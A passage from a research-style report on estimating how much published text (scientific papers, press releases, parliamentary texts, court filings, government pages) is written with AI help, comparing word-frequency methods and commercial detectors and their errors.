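Microsoft's figures don't show whether people use AI for an employer or for themselves. The documents that organisations publish are better evidence of that. Researchers can count how often words appear in a large collection of documents to estimate how much of it was written with AI. In 2024 they attributed about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases to LLMs, and about 24% of the text on one corporate press release service. Researchers using a newer method found signs of AI-assisted writing in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025. The evidence for rapid growth is strong, but the 89% figure depends on an assumption about how people would write today if LLMs didn't exist.

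### Counting words instead of judging documents

Some words became much more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) studied peer reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. In the 2024 reviews, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and ten times as likely to contain "commendable". One reviewer may use "commendable" out of personal preference, but thousands of reviewers are unlikely to have developed that preference in the same year.

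Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of the sentences that people write and 5% of those that an LLM writes. If it appears in 180 of 10,000 new sentences, or 1.8%, the LLM's estimated share of the 10,000 is (1.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 20%. People would have written about 80 of the 180 sentences and the LLM about 100. The estimate doesn't require knowing which sentences the LLM wrote, which nobody could tell.

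Liang and colleagues did this with all adjectives at once. They used reviews from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing, and had an LLM write reviews from the conference's own instructions. For each adjective they measured *h*, the share of human sentences containing it, and *m*, the share of LLM sentences containing it. To get *P*, the probability of a sentence if a person wrote it, they multiplied together *h* for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − *h* for every adjective not in it. They calculated *Q*, the probability if an LLM wrote it, from *m* in the same way. If α is the LLM's share of the collection, the probability of each sentence is

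(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

They then found the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable.

Researchers tested this mixture method on human and LLM reviews combined in known proportions. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, while the best of the detectors that classify texts one by one was off by up to 11.2 points. In real reviews at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, the estimated LLM share ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no significant increase.

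### Complaints, press releases and job postings up to 2024

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to documents from consumers, companies and UN country teams.

| Share of text attributed to LLMs | Before or soon after ChatGPT | Second half of 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer complaints about finance | 1.5% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
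| Corporate press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| Corporate press releases on PR Newswire | 2–3% | 16.4% | About 16% |
| UN press releases | 3.1% | 10.1% | 13.7% |

The 1.5% and 2–3% in the first column are false positives, because the text was written before ChatGPT existed. These rates are small enough that the later figures must mostly reflect real AI use. The 24% that news reports often give for corporate press releases comes from Newswire alone.

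The study also covered 304 million LinkedIn job postings up to October 2023. LLMs accounted for 3 to 4% of the text overall, but for 5 to 10% at small firms and up to 15% at small firms founded after 2015. The Census Bureau, by contrast, finds the highest rates of AI use at the largest firms. Liang and colleagues point out that large firms have more staff to write postings and often advertise the same job repeatedly, so they need less new text. A firm that uses AI heavily elsewhere can therefore have little AI-written text in its job postings.

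### The apparent plateau

In most of these collections, growth slowed sharply or stopped after late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggested that everyone inclined to use LLMs for this kind of writing might already be doing so, or that LLM text had become harder to recognise.

Later evidence shows that AI-assisted writing in general still had much room to grow. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the share of web pages with AI-generated text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year, reaching about one in four in August 2026. In a 2025 survey, 57% of communications professionals said they used AI to craft press releases (PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025)). That is a share of people, not text, so it can't be compared directly with the 16% or 24%.

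None of this later work repeats the measurement on complaints or press releases, so growth there may really have paused in 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used the mixture method on 1.1 million papers and found continued growth. Their estimate for computer science abstracts rose from about 18% in February 2024 to about 23% in September, so the method could evidently still detect growth that year.

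But its estimates get worse as LLMs change, because *m* comes from the writing of a particular model. In the example above, suppose the true share doubles from 20% to 40%, but newer models use the adjective in only 3% of sentences. It would then appear in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8% of all sentences, the same as before. A researcher who still assumed 5% would estimate the share at 20%.

### A method without samples of AI writing

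Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to do without *m*. They studied 1.19 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They counted whole documents, so *q* is the share of documents in which a word appears at least once, while *h* and *m* are the shares for human and AI-assisted documents. If α is the share of documents that are AI-assisted, then

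*q* = (1 − α)*h* + α*m*

and therefore

α = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

To estimate *h*, they fitted a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to later years. They didn't know *m*, but it can't be more than 1, because a word can't appear in more than 100% of documents. Setting *m* to 1 gives the lowest possible share:

α ≥ (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% that the earlier trend predicted. At least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts were therefore AI-assisted. The divisor is 0.67 because an LLM can add "these" only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. Even if LLMs added the word to every such abstract they worked on, they would have to work on a quarter of all abstracts to raise the total by 17 points.

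### From one word to 89% of papers

The true share must be higher than 25%, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted documents that contain at least one word from a longer list. They started with 379 words that had become unusually common in 2024, leaving out words tied to a research topic.

The lower bound depends heavily on the length of the word list. With only the 200 rarest words, the bound for abstracts in December 2025 is just 11%, because most AI-assisted abstracts contain none of them. Adding words that are more common brings *m* closer to 1 and the bound closer to the true share. But it also raises *h*, and once nearly every human-written paper contains a word from the list, too few papers remain to show a change. The researchers tried 19 cut-offs, rejected those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and used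 the highest remaining bound as their estimate. In a simulation with known shares, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

For the word list that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, the trend implies that about 16% of papers in 2025 should have contained none of the words, but only 5% did. If every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, people must have written that 5% without AI. Papers written without AI would then make up about 5/16 of the total, or 31%, and AI-assisted papers the other 69%.

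The researchers chose the best list for each part of a paper, and also repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words:

| Part of the paper | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
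| Whole paper | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

In December 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of AI somewhere, but a random passage from a paper showed them only 40% of the time (last row).

### Why earlier estimates for 2024 were lower

Earlier studies of word frequencies estimated that 12 to 16% of papers in 2024 were AI-assisted. They measured the gap *q* − *h*, which is always smaller than the bound used in the new method. For abstracts in December 2025, the word "these" gives a gap of 17% and a bound of 25%, while the best list gives an estimate of 68%.

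The 12% estimate comes from Gray (2025), *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*. Gray counted papers in all fields that contained at least two of eight marker words, such as "pivotal" and "crucial", and compared that count with what it would have been if it had kept growing at its fastest yearly rate from before ChatGPT. In 2024, there were about 730,000 more of these papers than projected. As a check, Gray did the same for papers containing "red", "blue" or "yellow" and found an excess of only 0.6%. Gray concluded that around 10% of papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of AI involvement. The 12% is better read as a minimum, because the calculation misses AI-assisted papers that contain fewer than two of the eight words and those that would have contained two anyway.

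Some of the researchers behind the new study had previously estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were AI-assisted. With the new method, the estimate for that year is 31%. Kobak at first suspected a calculation error, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026).

The further rise to 52% for whole papers comes from counting AI use in any section. An author who wrote the abstract without AI but had an LLM rewrite two paragraphs of the discussion would count only in the whole-paper figure. Some of the rise could also be an artefact of document length.

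### The check against surveys

Holzwarth and colleagues compared their results with surveys of researchers. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, about 71% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, close to the 77% estimate for papers published that year. Holzwarth and colleagues add that people may under-report their use.

This agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. At most 557 people answered Wiley's question, some of them from outside universities, and someone who uses AI for writing doesn't necessarily use it on every paper. Most papers also have several authors, which raises the share of papers written with AI above the share of people who use it. If two authors each independently have a 45% chance of using AI on a paper, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.55², or about 70%.

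A larger survey, from March 2026, covered 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions. Of these, 44.6% used AI every time or almost every time they polished or edited a paper, according to the Japanese column *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*. That could be compatible with 89% of papers, given co-authors and occasional users, but also with a considerably lower figure.

Authors' own statements in their papers are a much poorer guide to AI use. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM. Less than 1% of astronomy papers did so in 2025.

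### When people copy or avoid AI's vocabulary

*h* is the weakest part of these methods, because nobody can observe how people would write today without LLMs. Words that ChatGPT favours have also become more common in podcasts and academic talks, including in unscripted speech. A scientist who has picked up "delve" from colleagues may write it without using AI. If this kind of copying had reduced the share of human-written papers with none of the words from 16% to 10% in the example above, the estimate would fall from 69% to 50%.

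Other writers avoid words that they associate with AI, which makes the estimates too low. The frequency of "delve" dropped after researchers publicised it in early 2024 as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous markers kept rising. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether copying or avoidance has the larger effect, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of people editing with LLMs. They also accept that extending a trend from 2018–2022 becomes less reliable every year.

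Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tested a similar method on years before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate was zero. Even when predicting four years ahead, the method found a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that ordinary changes in vocabulary cause little error, but the test can't rule out error from people copying AI's vocabulary in their own writing, which hadn't started yet.

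Lee also found that in 2026, 7.3% of Korean abstracts with a marker word contained an older, plainer verb, compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. Authors who picked up new words one at a time would have less reason to drop the older verbs from the same abstracts. The pattern better fits an LLM rewriting whole abstracts, although Lee notes that an author who had adopted the entire style would also produce it.

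Changes in what researchers study can also affect word frequencies. Lee's lower bound for Korean abstracts in 2026 is 33.0%, but it falls to 14.7% if the word list includes only words that three LLMs independently judged to be matters of style. With Holzwarth and colleagues' method, Lee gets 72.1% for the same year. The growth is clear in all three estimates, but the level depends heavily on choices that can't be settled from the data. Lee cites Topaz and Bahl's objection that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI.

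### Changing models

New LLMs overuse different words from older ones, so a list of marker words has "a short shelf life" (*How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026). Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026 (*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, 2026).

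An analyst who ignored this could mistake fainter traces for less use. To avoid that, Saad and Ting measured the strength of the traces separately for each period, using 392 papers whose authors said they had used an LLM. They found AI assistance in 20% of astronomy papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

This correction depends on whether authors who disclose AI use write like those who don't. If the disclosing authors used marker words twice as heavily as the others, the 2025 estimate would rise by 22 percentage points. Different assumptions about human vocabulary could raise it to about 80%. Every variant Saad and Ting tried gave at least 36%.

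### Language background

For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues put the share of AI-assisted papers at 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 28% in the United Kingdom. They estimated 37% for all countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest. A large difference is plausible because researchers who write in a second language have more reason to use an LLM.

The 37% figure for English-speaking countries is much less certain. Authors there already used words from the list in 92% of papers in 2022, so few papers were left that could show a change. The 37% would become about 46% if the true value of *h* for 2025 were one percentage point below the trend, and about 25% if it were one point above. The same errors would change the 72% by less than two points.

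The mixture method may count non-native speakers' normal style as AI if its sample of human writing comes mostly from native speakers. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) describes a way to check this by running the method on papers from 2021, where any AI use it finds is an error. The check compares results from one worldwide sample of human writing with results from a separate sample for each country and field.

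A commercial detector that scores passages one at a time gives a similar ranking of countries. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* used one on papers from 13 journals and found AI-written passages in 32% of South Korean papers from 2025, 26% of Chinese ones and 7.4% of American ones. The detector flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, so the differences between countries are probably real, even if their size is uncertain.

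### Document length

Longer documents are more likely to contain any given word at least once. Saad and Ting found that this can badly distort the results of Holzwarth and colleagues' method. When they applied it to astronomy papers from 2025, it gave an AI share of 47% with 38 marker words and 51% with ten words that LLMs would not be expected to favour, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". The median paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and the method counted the extra words as a sign of AI. Saad and Ting avoid this in their own estimates by measuring how often marker words appear relative to a paper's length.

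This is a serious reason to doubt the 89% for whole biomedical papers. The results for 255-word passages are more trustworthy because the passages are all about the same length. The December 2025 estimate for the discussion section is 68%. Any paper with AI-assisted text in its discussion counts as AI-assisted, so the share of whole papers must be at least as high. Length therefore can't explain the finding that a large majority of these papers involved AI, though that finding still depends on the assumption about human vocabulary.

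### Editing and drafting

The mixture method estimates a share of text, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate a share of papers. If an LLM had rewritten ten of the 200 sentences in every paper, the first figure would be 5% and the second 100%. The 24% for press releases in 2024 and the 89% for papers in 2025 therefore can't be compared as levels of AI use.

When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human-written reviews, their method's estimate of LLM text barely rose. When an LLM expanded short outlines into full reviews, the method counted them as LLM text, although the ideas came from a person. The method can also miss AI drafts that people have heavily edited, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*.

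Marker words are a less clear guide to what kind of help authors got from AI. Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language, yet their papers contained marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate. Lee had LLMs edit and draft Korean abstracts, and found that light editing could not produce the vocabulary of 2026 even if every author had used it. Some authors may be understating their use. Others may have asked an LLM to improve their English and received rewritten paragraphs. Gray warns that word frequencies can't distinguish polishing from drafting in any particular paper.

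She's results suggest that long AI-written passages are much rarer than AI assistance. The detector flagged a passage as AI-written in only 12.4% of the 2025 papers, compared with Holzwarth and colleagues' figure of 77% for AI assistance of any kind. The samples differ, and She's sample included some very selective journals, but that is unlikely to account for a sixfold difference.

Word frequencies are also of limited use for studying a single institution. If a ministry publishes 200 press releases a year, that is too few for a precise estimate. If half of them contained "these" and the expected share were 33%, the lower bound would be 25%, but sampling error alone could put it between about 15% and 36%. Estimating the expected share would also require several years of similar press releases from before ChatGPT.

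## AI detectors applied to official documents

AI-text detectors score each document separately, unlike counts of marker words, so researchers can use them to compare individual offices. In 2026, researchers ran detectors on publications by the US and Chinese governments and on texts from the British and Swedish parliaments. They found signs of AI-assisted writing more often than in earlier years, but still in a minority of documents and hardly ever in formal rules. Because these shares are so small, detector errors can account for much of the result.

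### Ten sources in the United States and China

For a pilot study presented in July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese official sources. They took up to 100 documents per source from each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, stopping on 25 April 2026. The 2021 documents are the baseline, because hardly any officials had access to an LLM then.

Atkinson and O'Bryan used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into passages, classifies each one and reports the fraction of the text classified as AI-generated. In 2021 the average fraction was 0.01 or less for every source. By 2026 it was 0.05 for the American sources (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese sources (0.02 to 0.12), with each source weighted equally.

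| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average AI fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Chinese science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (news) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
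| US Federal Register (AI-related documents) | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| China's State Council (AI-related policy documents) | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese government portal (commentary on AI-related policy) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese ministries (AI-related documents) | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office (news) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

These are fractions of text, not shares of documents, so an average of 0.10 could come from one fully flagged document in ten.

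Only the top four sources show a statistically significant signal in 2026. The intervals for the two countries overlap almost completely, so the pilot doesn't show that Chinese officials use AI more than American ones. The ranking also depends on which sources the pilot included. Without *PLA Daily*, the Chinese average would be about 0.05, the same as the American one.

Some of the samples are tiny. DARPA's 0.08 amounts to about one document's worth of flagged text among 13. The White House science office's interval is exactly zero only because all five of its documents scored zero and the method estimates uncertainty by resampling those same documents. If 45% of the office's releases contained AI text, a random sample of five would still have none about one time in twenty.

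Pangram's maker reports good performance in Chinese, but Atkinson and O'Bryan say there is little independent validation. The low scores for 2021 suggest that Pangram rarely flags what Chinese officials write themselves, but they don't show how much AI text it misses. A different detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the non-English AI text in tests for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. If Pangram misses even slightly more AI text in Chinese than in English, the Chinese figures are too low compared with the American ones.

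The company behind Pangram also helped fund the pilot with a grant. It benefits when researchers present its product as a way to monitor governments, though the grant isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

### Offices near to and far from policymaking

In the United States, the highest scores come from *Military Review*, which publishes essays on doctrine and operations, and DARPA's news, which is mostly publicity for its research programmes. Both are some distance from policymaking. The White House science office and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, are closer to AI policy and score near zero.

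Atkinson and O'Bryan see nearly the reverse in China. The Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry both have high scores. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, and the ministry administers national science policy and serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on science.

The contrast is weaker when one compares types of document rather than offices. The Cyberspace Administration's sample combines eleven sections of its website, including rules, news and commentary. One of the documents that Pangram flagged in full is an essay praising a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors. Policy documents from the State Council, China's cabinet, score 0.01, and those from ministries score 0.00. Formal rules and policy documents therefore show almost no sign of AI in either country, and the apparent difference may mostly reflect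 genre. Genre can't explain everything, though, because commentary on the Chinese government portal also scores only 0.01.

Serving officers and defence researchers write most of *Military Review*, so its detector score reflects the habits of individual contributors more than any decision by the Army. The score is still information about a department that doesn't have to publish an AI inventory.

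### Two sets of figures for the British and Swedish parliaments

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one detector for English and one for Swedish. For each language, they took 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020 and had an LLM summarise them, then write new texts from the summaries. Each detector learned a weight for each word and pair of words from the difference between the two sets, and it classifies a text by adding up the weights. For example, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI and "UK" towards a human author.

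The Swedish texts are motions, in which members of parliament propose measures. The British ones are written statements from Hansard, the official record, although the study later calls them motions too. Ministers normally make these statements, so they are better evidence of AI use in government departments than among ordinary MPs.

Suvanto and colleagues applied the detectors first to each text as a whole and then to each paragraph. In the second test, a text counted as flagged if at least one of its paragraphs was flagged.

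| Period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| UK, 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| UK, 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| UK, early 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Sweden, 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Sweden, 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

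The researchers' two universities publicised different parts of these results. Edinburgh Napier University (2026) gave only the paragraph figures for Britain, where texts with some AI content rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15% in 2026. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* gave both sets of figures for Sweden. It also reported that the detector had made only one mistake on texts from 2021, which is true of the whole-text test. In the paragraph test, the British detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of the 2021 texts, or about 18.

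The paragraph test produces more false flags because each paragraph is another chance for one. If the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of human-written paragraphs, a human-written text with eight paragraphs has about a 2.4% chance of at least one false flag.

Edinburgh Napier's 3.5% figure for 2022 must be almost entirely error, because nearly all of those texts were written before ChatGPT was released. The university reported that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content. At an error rate of 2.4 to 3.5%, roughly 90 to 140 of the 243 would be false positives.

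The growth since then is too large for such errors to explain, unless the detector now mistakes human writing for AI writing much more often. But the latest British figures are imprecise. They are consistent with the detector flagging 7 of about 330 texts in the whole-text test and 51 in the paragraph test, which gives the 15.5% figure a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

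The Swedish whole-text figure is the most solid result in the study, since it rose from 0.03% to 6.5%. It covers only longer motions, because Suvanto and colleagues excluded those under 2,000 characters, which made up more than half of the total. Chalmers says approximately 3,000 motions were submitted to parliament in the last session, but that appears to be the number left after this exclusion.

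Both universities reported no significant difference between the two countries. Yet Sweden's rate is three times Britain's in the whole-text test but lower in the paragraph test. Suvanto and colleagues warn that the two countries' rates may not be comparable, because the languages and detectors differ.

None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and read every text that contained one.

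### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector's flags include some human texts and leave out some AI-assisted ones. The flagged share is therefore

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted texts that the detector catches. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

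The calculation for Britain in 2026 uses a flagged share of 15% and a false positive rate of 3.5%, taken from 2022. If the detector catches 80% of AI-assisted texts, the true share is 0.115 ÷ 0.765, or 15%, which matches the flagged share because the false positives and missed texts cancel out. If it catches only 50%, the true share is 0.115 ÷ 0.465, or 25%. If it catches all of them, the true share is 12%.

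Nobody knows the detectors' sensitivity for real parliamentary texts. The English detector classified 95% of test paragraphs correctly, but the same LLMs that supplied its training examples had written the AI test paragraphs in full. A civil servant's draft that a different model has tidied up is harder to recognise. The correction can also mislead if the false positive rate has changed since 2022, for example because people have picked up phrases from chatbots.

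Suvanto and colleagues could have reduced the problem with a stricter threshold. On the 2021 texts, one such threshold cut false positives in the paragraph test to nearly zero and still classified about 90% of the British texts. They did not publish rates for the later years at that threshold.

### Independent tests of detectors

Commercial detectors do well on ordinary human and AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several of them. According to a summary by Shah and Levy, who study AI in the courts, only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. It missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI texts.

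In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram and two competitors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 500-word passages of blogs, fiction and scientific writing:

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI, simple prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitating a given author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

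The zero false-positive rates come from 495 human-written passages, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an archive of 5,000 human-written press releases would produce about 30 false flags. Detectors had difficulty with scientific prose, and they may have the same difficulty with official documents, which can be just as formal and technical. An official who gives a chatbot last year's report to imitate is doing much the same thing as Epoch did in its imitation test. Epoch didn't test government writing, Chinese text, or human drafts that an LLM had edited.

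Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 118 of the 1,000 differently, including 108 that Pangram had labelled as AI. The comparison can't show whether Pangram flagged too many articles or GPTZero missed many that were written with AI.

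Much of the evidence on official and professional documents relies on some version of Pangram. If Pangram is less accurate on formal prose, several studies share that flaw, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Government web pages

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI in about 1% of pages on .gov sites, compared with around 10% on .com sites. Pew sampled 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive and ran them through Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector.

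Open Pangram flagged 0.76% of 669 .gov pages from the first half of 2026, or about five pages, compared with 0.41% of 445, or about two, from early 2021. Among all pages in the sample from before ChatGPT, it flagged around 1%, according to Pew Research Center, and those flags were presumably false. The .gov data therefore contain no clear sign of AI writing.

American officials may still be using AI to write for the web, because a page in the 2026 sample may date from 2012. Across all sites, Pew found signs of AI on 10% of pages in July 2026, but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew doesn't give a separate figure for .gov pages published after ChatGPT's release.

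*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives a much higher estimate for .gov, 5.8% in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The correction alone can't plausibly explain the difference. Even with no false positives, Open Pangram would have to detect only 13% of AI-assisted .gov pages for a true share of 5.8% to appear as 0.76%. The studies also sampled and weighted pages differently, and Pew's five pages are a very small basis for comparison. The higher estimate rose by only 4.0 points from December 2021, which implies that the model estimated AI text on about 1.8% of .gov pages a year before ChatGPT, so the increase is probably a better guide than the 5.8%.

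### Court filings and company statements

Much larger changes have appeared in American court filings. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) sampled 200 federal civil complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the share it would flag among all complaints from early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%.

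The real share may be higher, because the archive underrepresents complaints by people without a lawyer. Its documents come from users of a browser extension, many of them lawyers and journalists. *The New Pro Se* studied complaints by people without a lawyer directly, in civil rights and certain other cases. Using a different method, it put the flagged share at 13.9% of complaints written since generative AI arrived, after subtracting the rate from before. That average covers several years, so it can't be compared with Shah and Levy's figure for 2026 alone.

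Shah and Levy also have evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. The share of federal civil cases that people brought or defended without a lawyer was about 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was mostly in simpler kinds of cases, where a well-drafted document matters most. The timing and pattern fit the rise in text flagged as AI-written, though other causes are possible.

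Litigants and their lawyers write complaints, so this is evidence about the AI-assisted filings courts have to handle, not about the courts' own use of AI.

In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons ran two commercial detectors on earnings calls, in which company managers present results to investors and answer questions. AI-like text increased significantly in prepared remarks after GPT-4's release in early 2023, but not in managers' answers. If managers had just started to talk like chatbots, their answers should have changed too. *More Than Human* also found AI-generated language in calls across many firms and industries, and the amount grew over time.

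*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 and found measurable AI text in 105, or 0.3%. Even at the error rate of one in 800 from Shah and Levy's older complaints, about 40 of those 105 would be false positives. Analysts may have avoided AI in those years, or used it for work that leaves no trace in the final wording.

### What published text cannot show

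Even a perfect AI detector run on every court opinion would miss almost all of US federal judges' reported AI use. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% used it for legal research and only 1.8%, about two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. Judges may be reluctant to admit to AI drafting, and those who use AI may have been more willing to reply, but neither is likely to change the finding that drafting is less common than other uses.

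Detectors also miss officials' use of AI for coding or analysis, and they miss most government writing because it is internal. In the GovChat logs, only 10% of threads were about public outreach.

If an official writes a speech in Welsh and has an LLM translate it into English, the English wording is AI-generated, though the ideas are the official's. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to its documentation, Pangram 4.1 is not meant to handle AI translations. Translation would therefore make a detector's score for a multilingual body such as the EU hard to interpret.

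Detectors also can't show whether AI influenced a decision. If a minister decides on a policy in a meeting and an adviser drafts the announcement with ChatGPT, the detector flags the announcement even though AI had no part in the decision. If a minister asks ChatGPT which of three policies to choose and then writes the announcement without AI, there is nothing for the detector to find, although this case matters far more to someone worried about AI's influence on government.

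### Evasion and false accusations

People can try to hide AI writing by rewording it. Atkinson and O'Bryan chose Pangram partly because earlier evaluations had found that it could still detect AI writing after paraphrasing or the use of "humanizing" tools, which reword text to look less like AI. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that humanizing largely eliminated high Pangram scores in academic texts from 2023 to 2025. The result probably depends on the tool and the version of the detector, so one year's test results may not hold the next year.

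Suvanto and colleagues tried to fool their own detector with one AI-written paragraph. The paragraph scored about 13.6, where anything above zero counts as AI. Replacing several words with synonyms lowered the score to 2.9, and an online humanizer barely changed it. When they asked Gemini to make the text sound more human, the score fell to about −0.3, just low enough to pass as human-written, though the paragraph became much shorter.

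Officials have had little reason so far to disguise their use of AI. That could change if outsiders begin to monitor ministries' AI use through their press releases. A falling detector score might then reflect better disguise rather than less AI use.

Detectors can also lead to false accusations. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* recorded no conclusive finding at the time of writing. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against people who write in a second language, as many in international organisations do.

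A single flag is less reliable when AI writing is rare. If a detector catches 80% of texts involving AI and wrongly flags 3.5% of the rest, about a fifth of the British texts flagged in the paragraph test in 2026 (ten of 51) would be false positives. In 2023, when far fewer texts involved AI, the share would have been nearly four fifths.

For this reason, Atkinson and O'Bryan advise against confident claims about individual documents. They propose scoring a fixed set of sources every month, publishing the selection rules in advance, and searching an office's contracts or interviewing its staff when its score rises.

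## What the signals share and where they conflict

Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, according to Goldschlag. Matching the definitions narrows that range, but much of it remains. The nine measures also miss some of the same kinds of AI use, so adding them together would not give a complete count.

In the table below, "low" means that a measure probably understates AI use in the group that people usually quote it for.

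| Measure | Main bias | Delay | Who controls the data | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey of businesses | Low | Under a month | Census Bureau | Reword the question |
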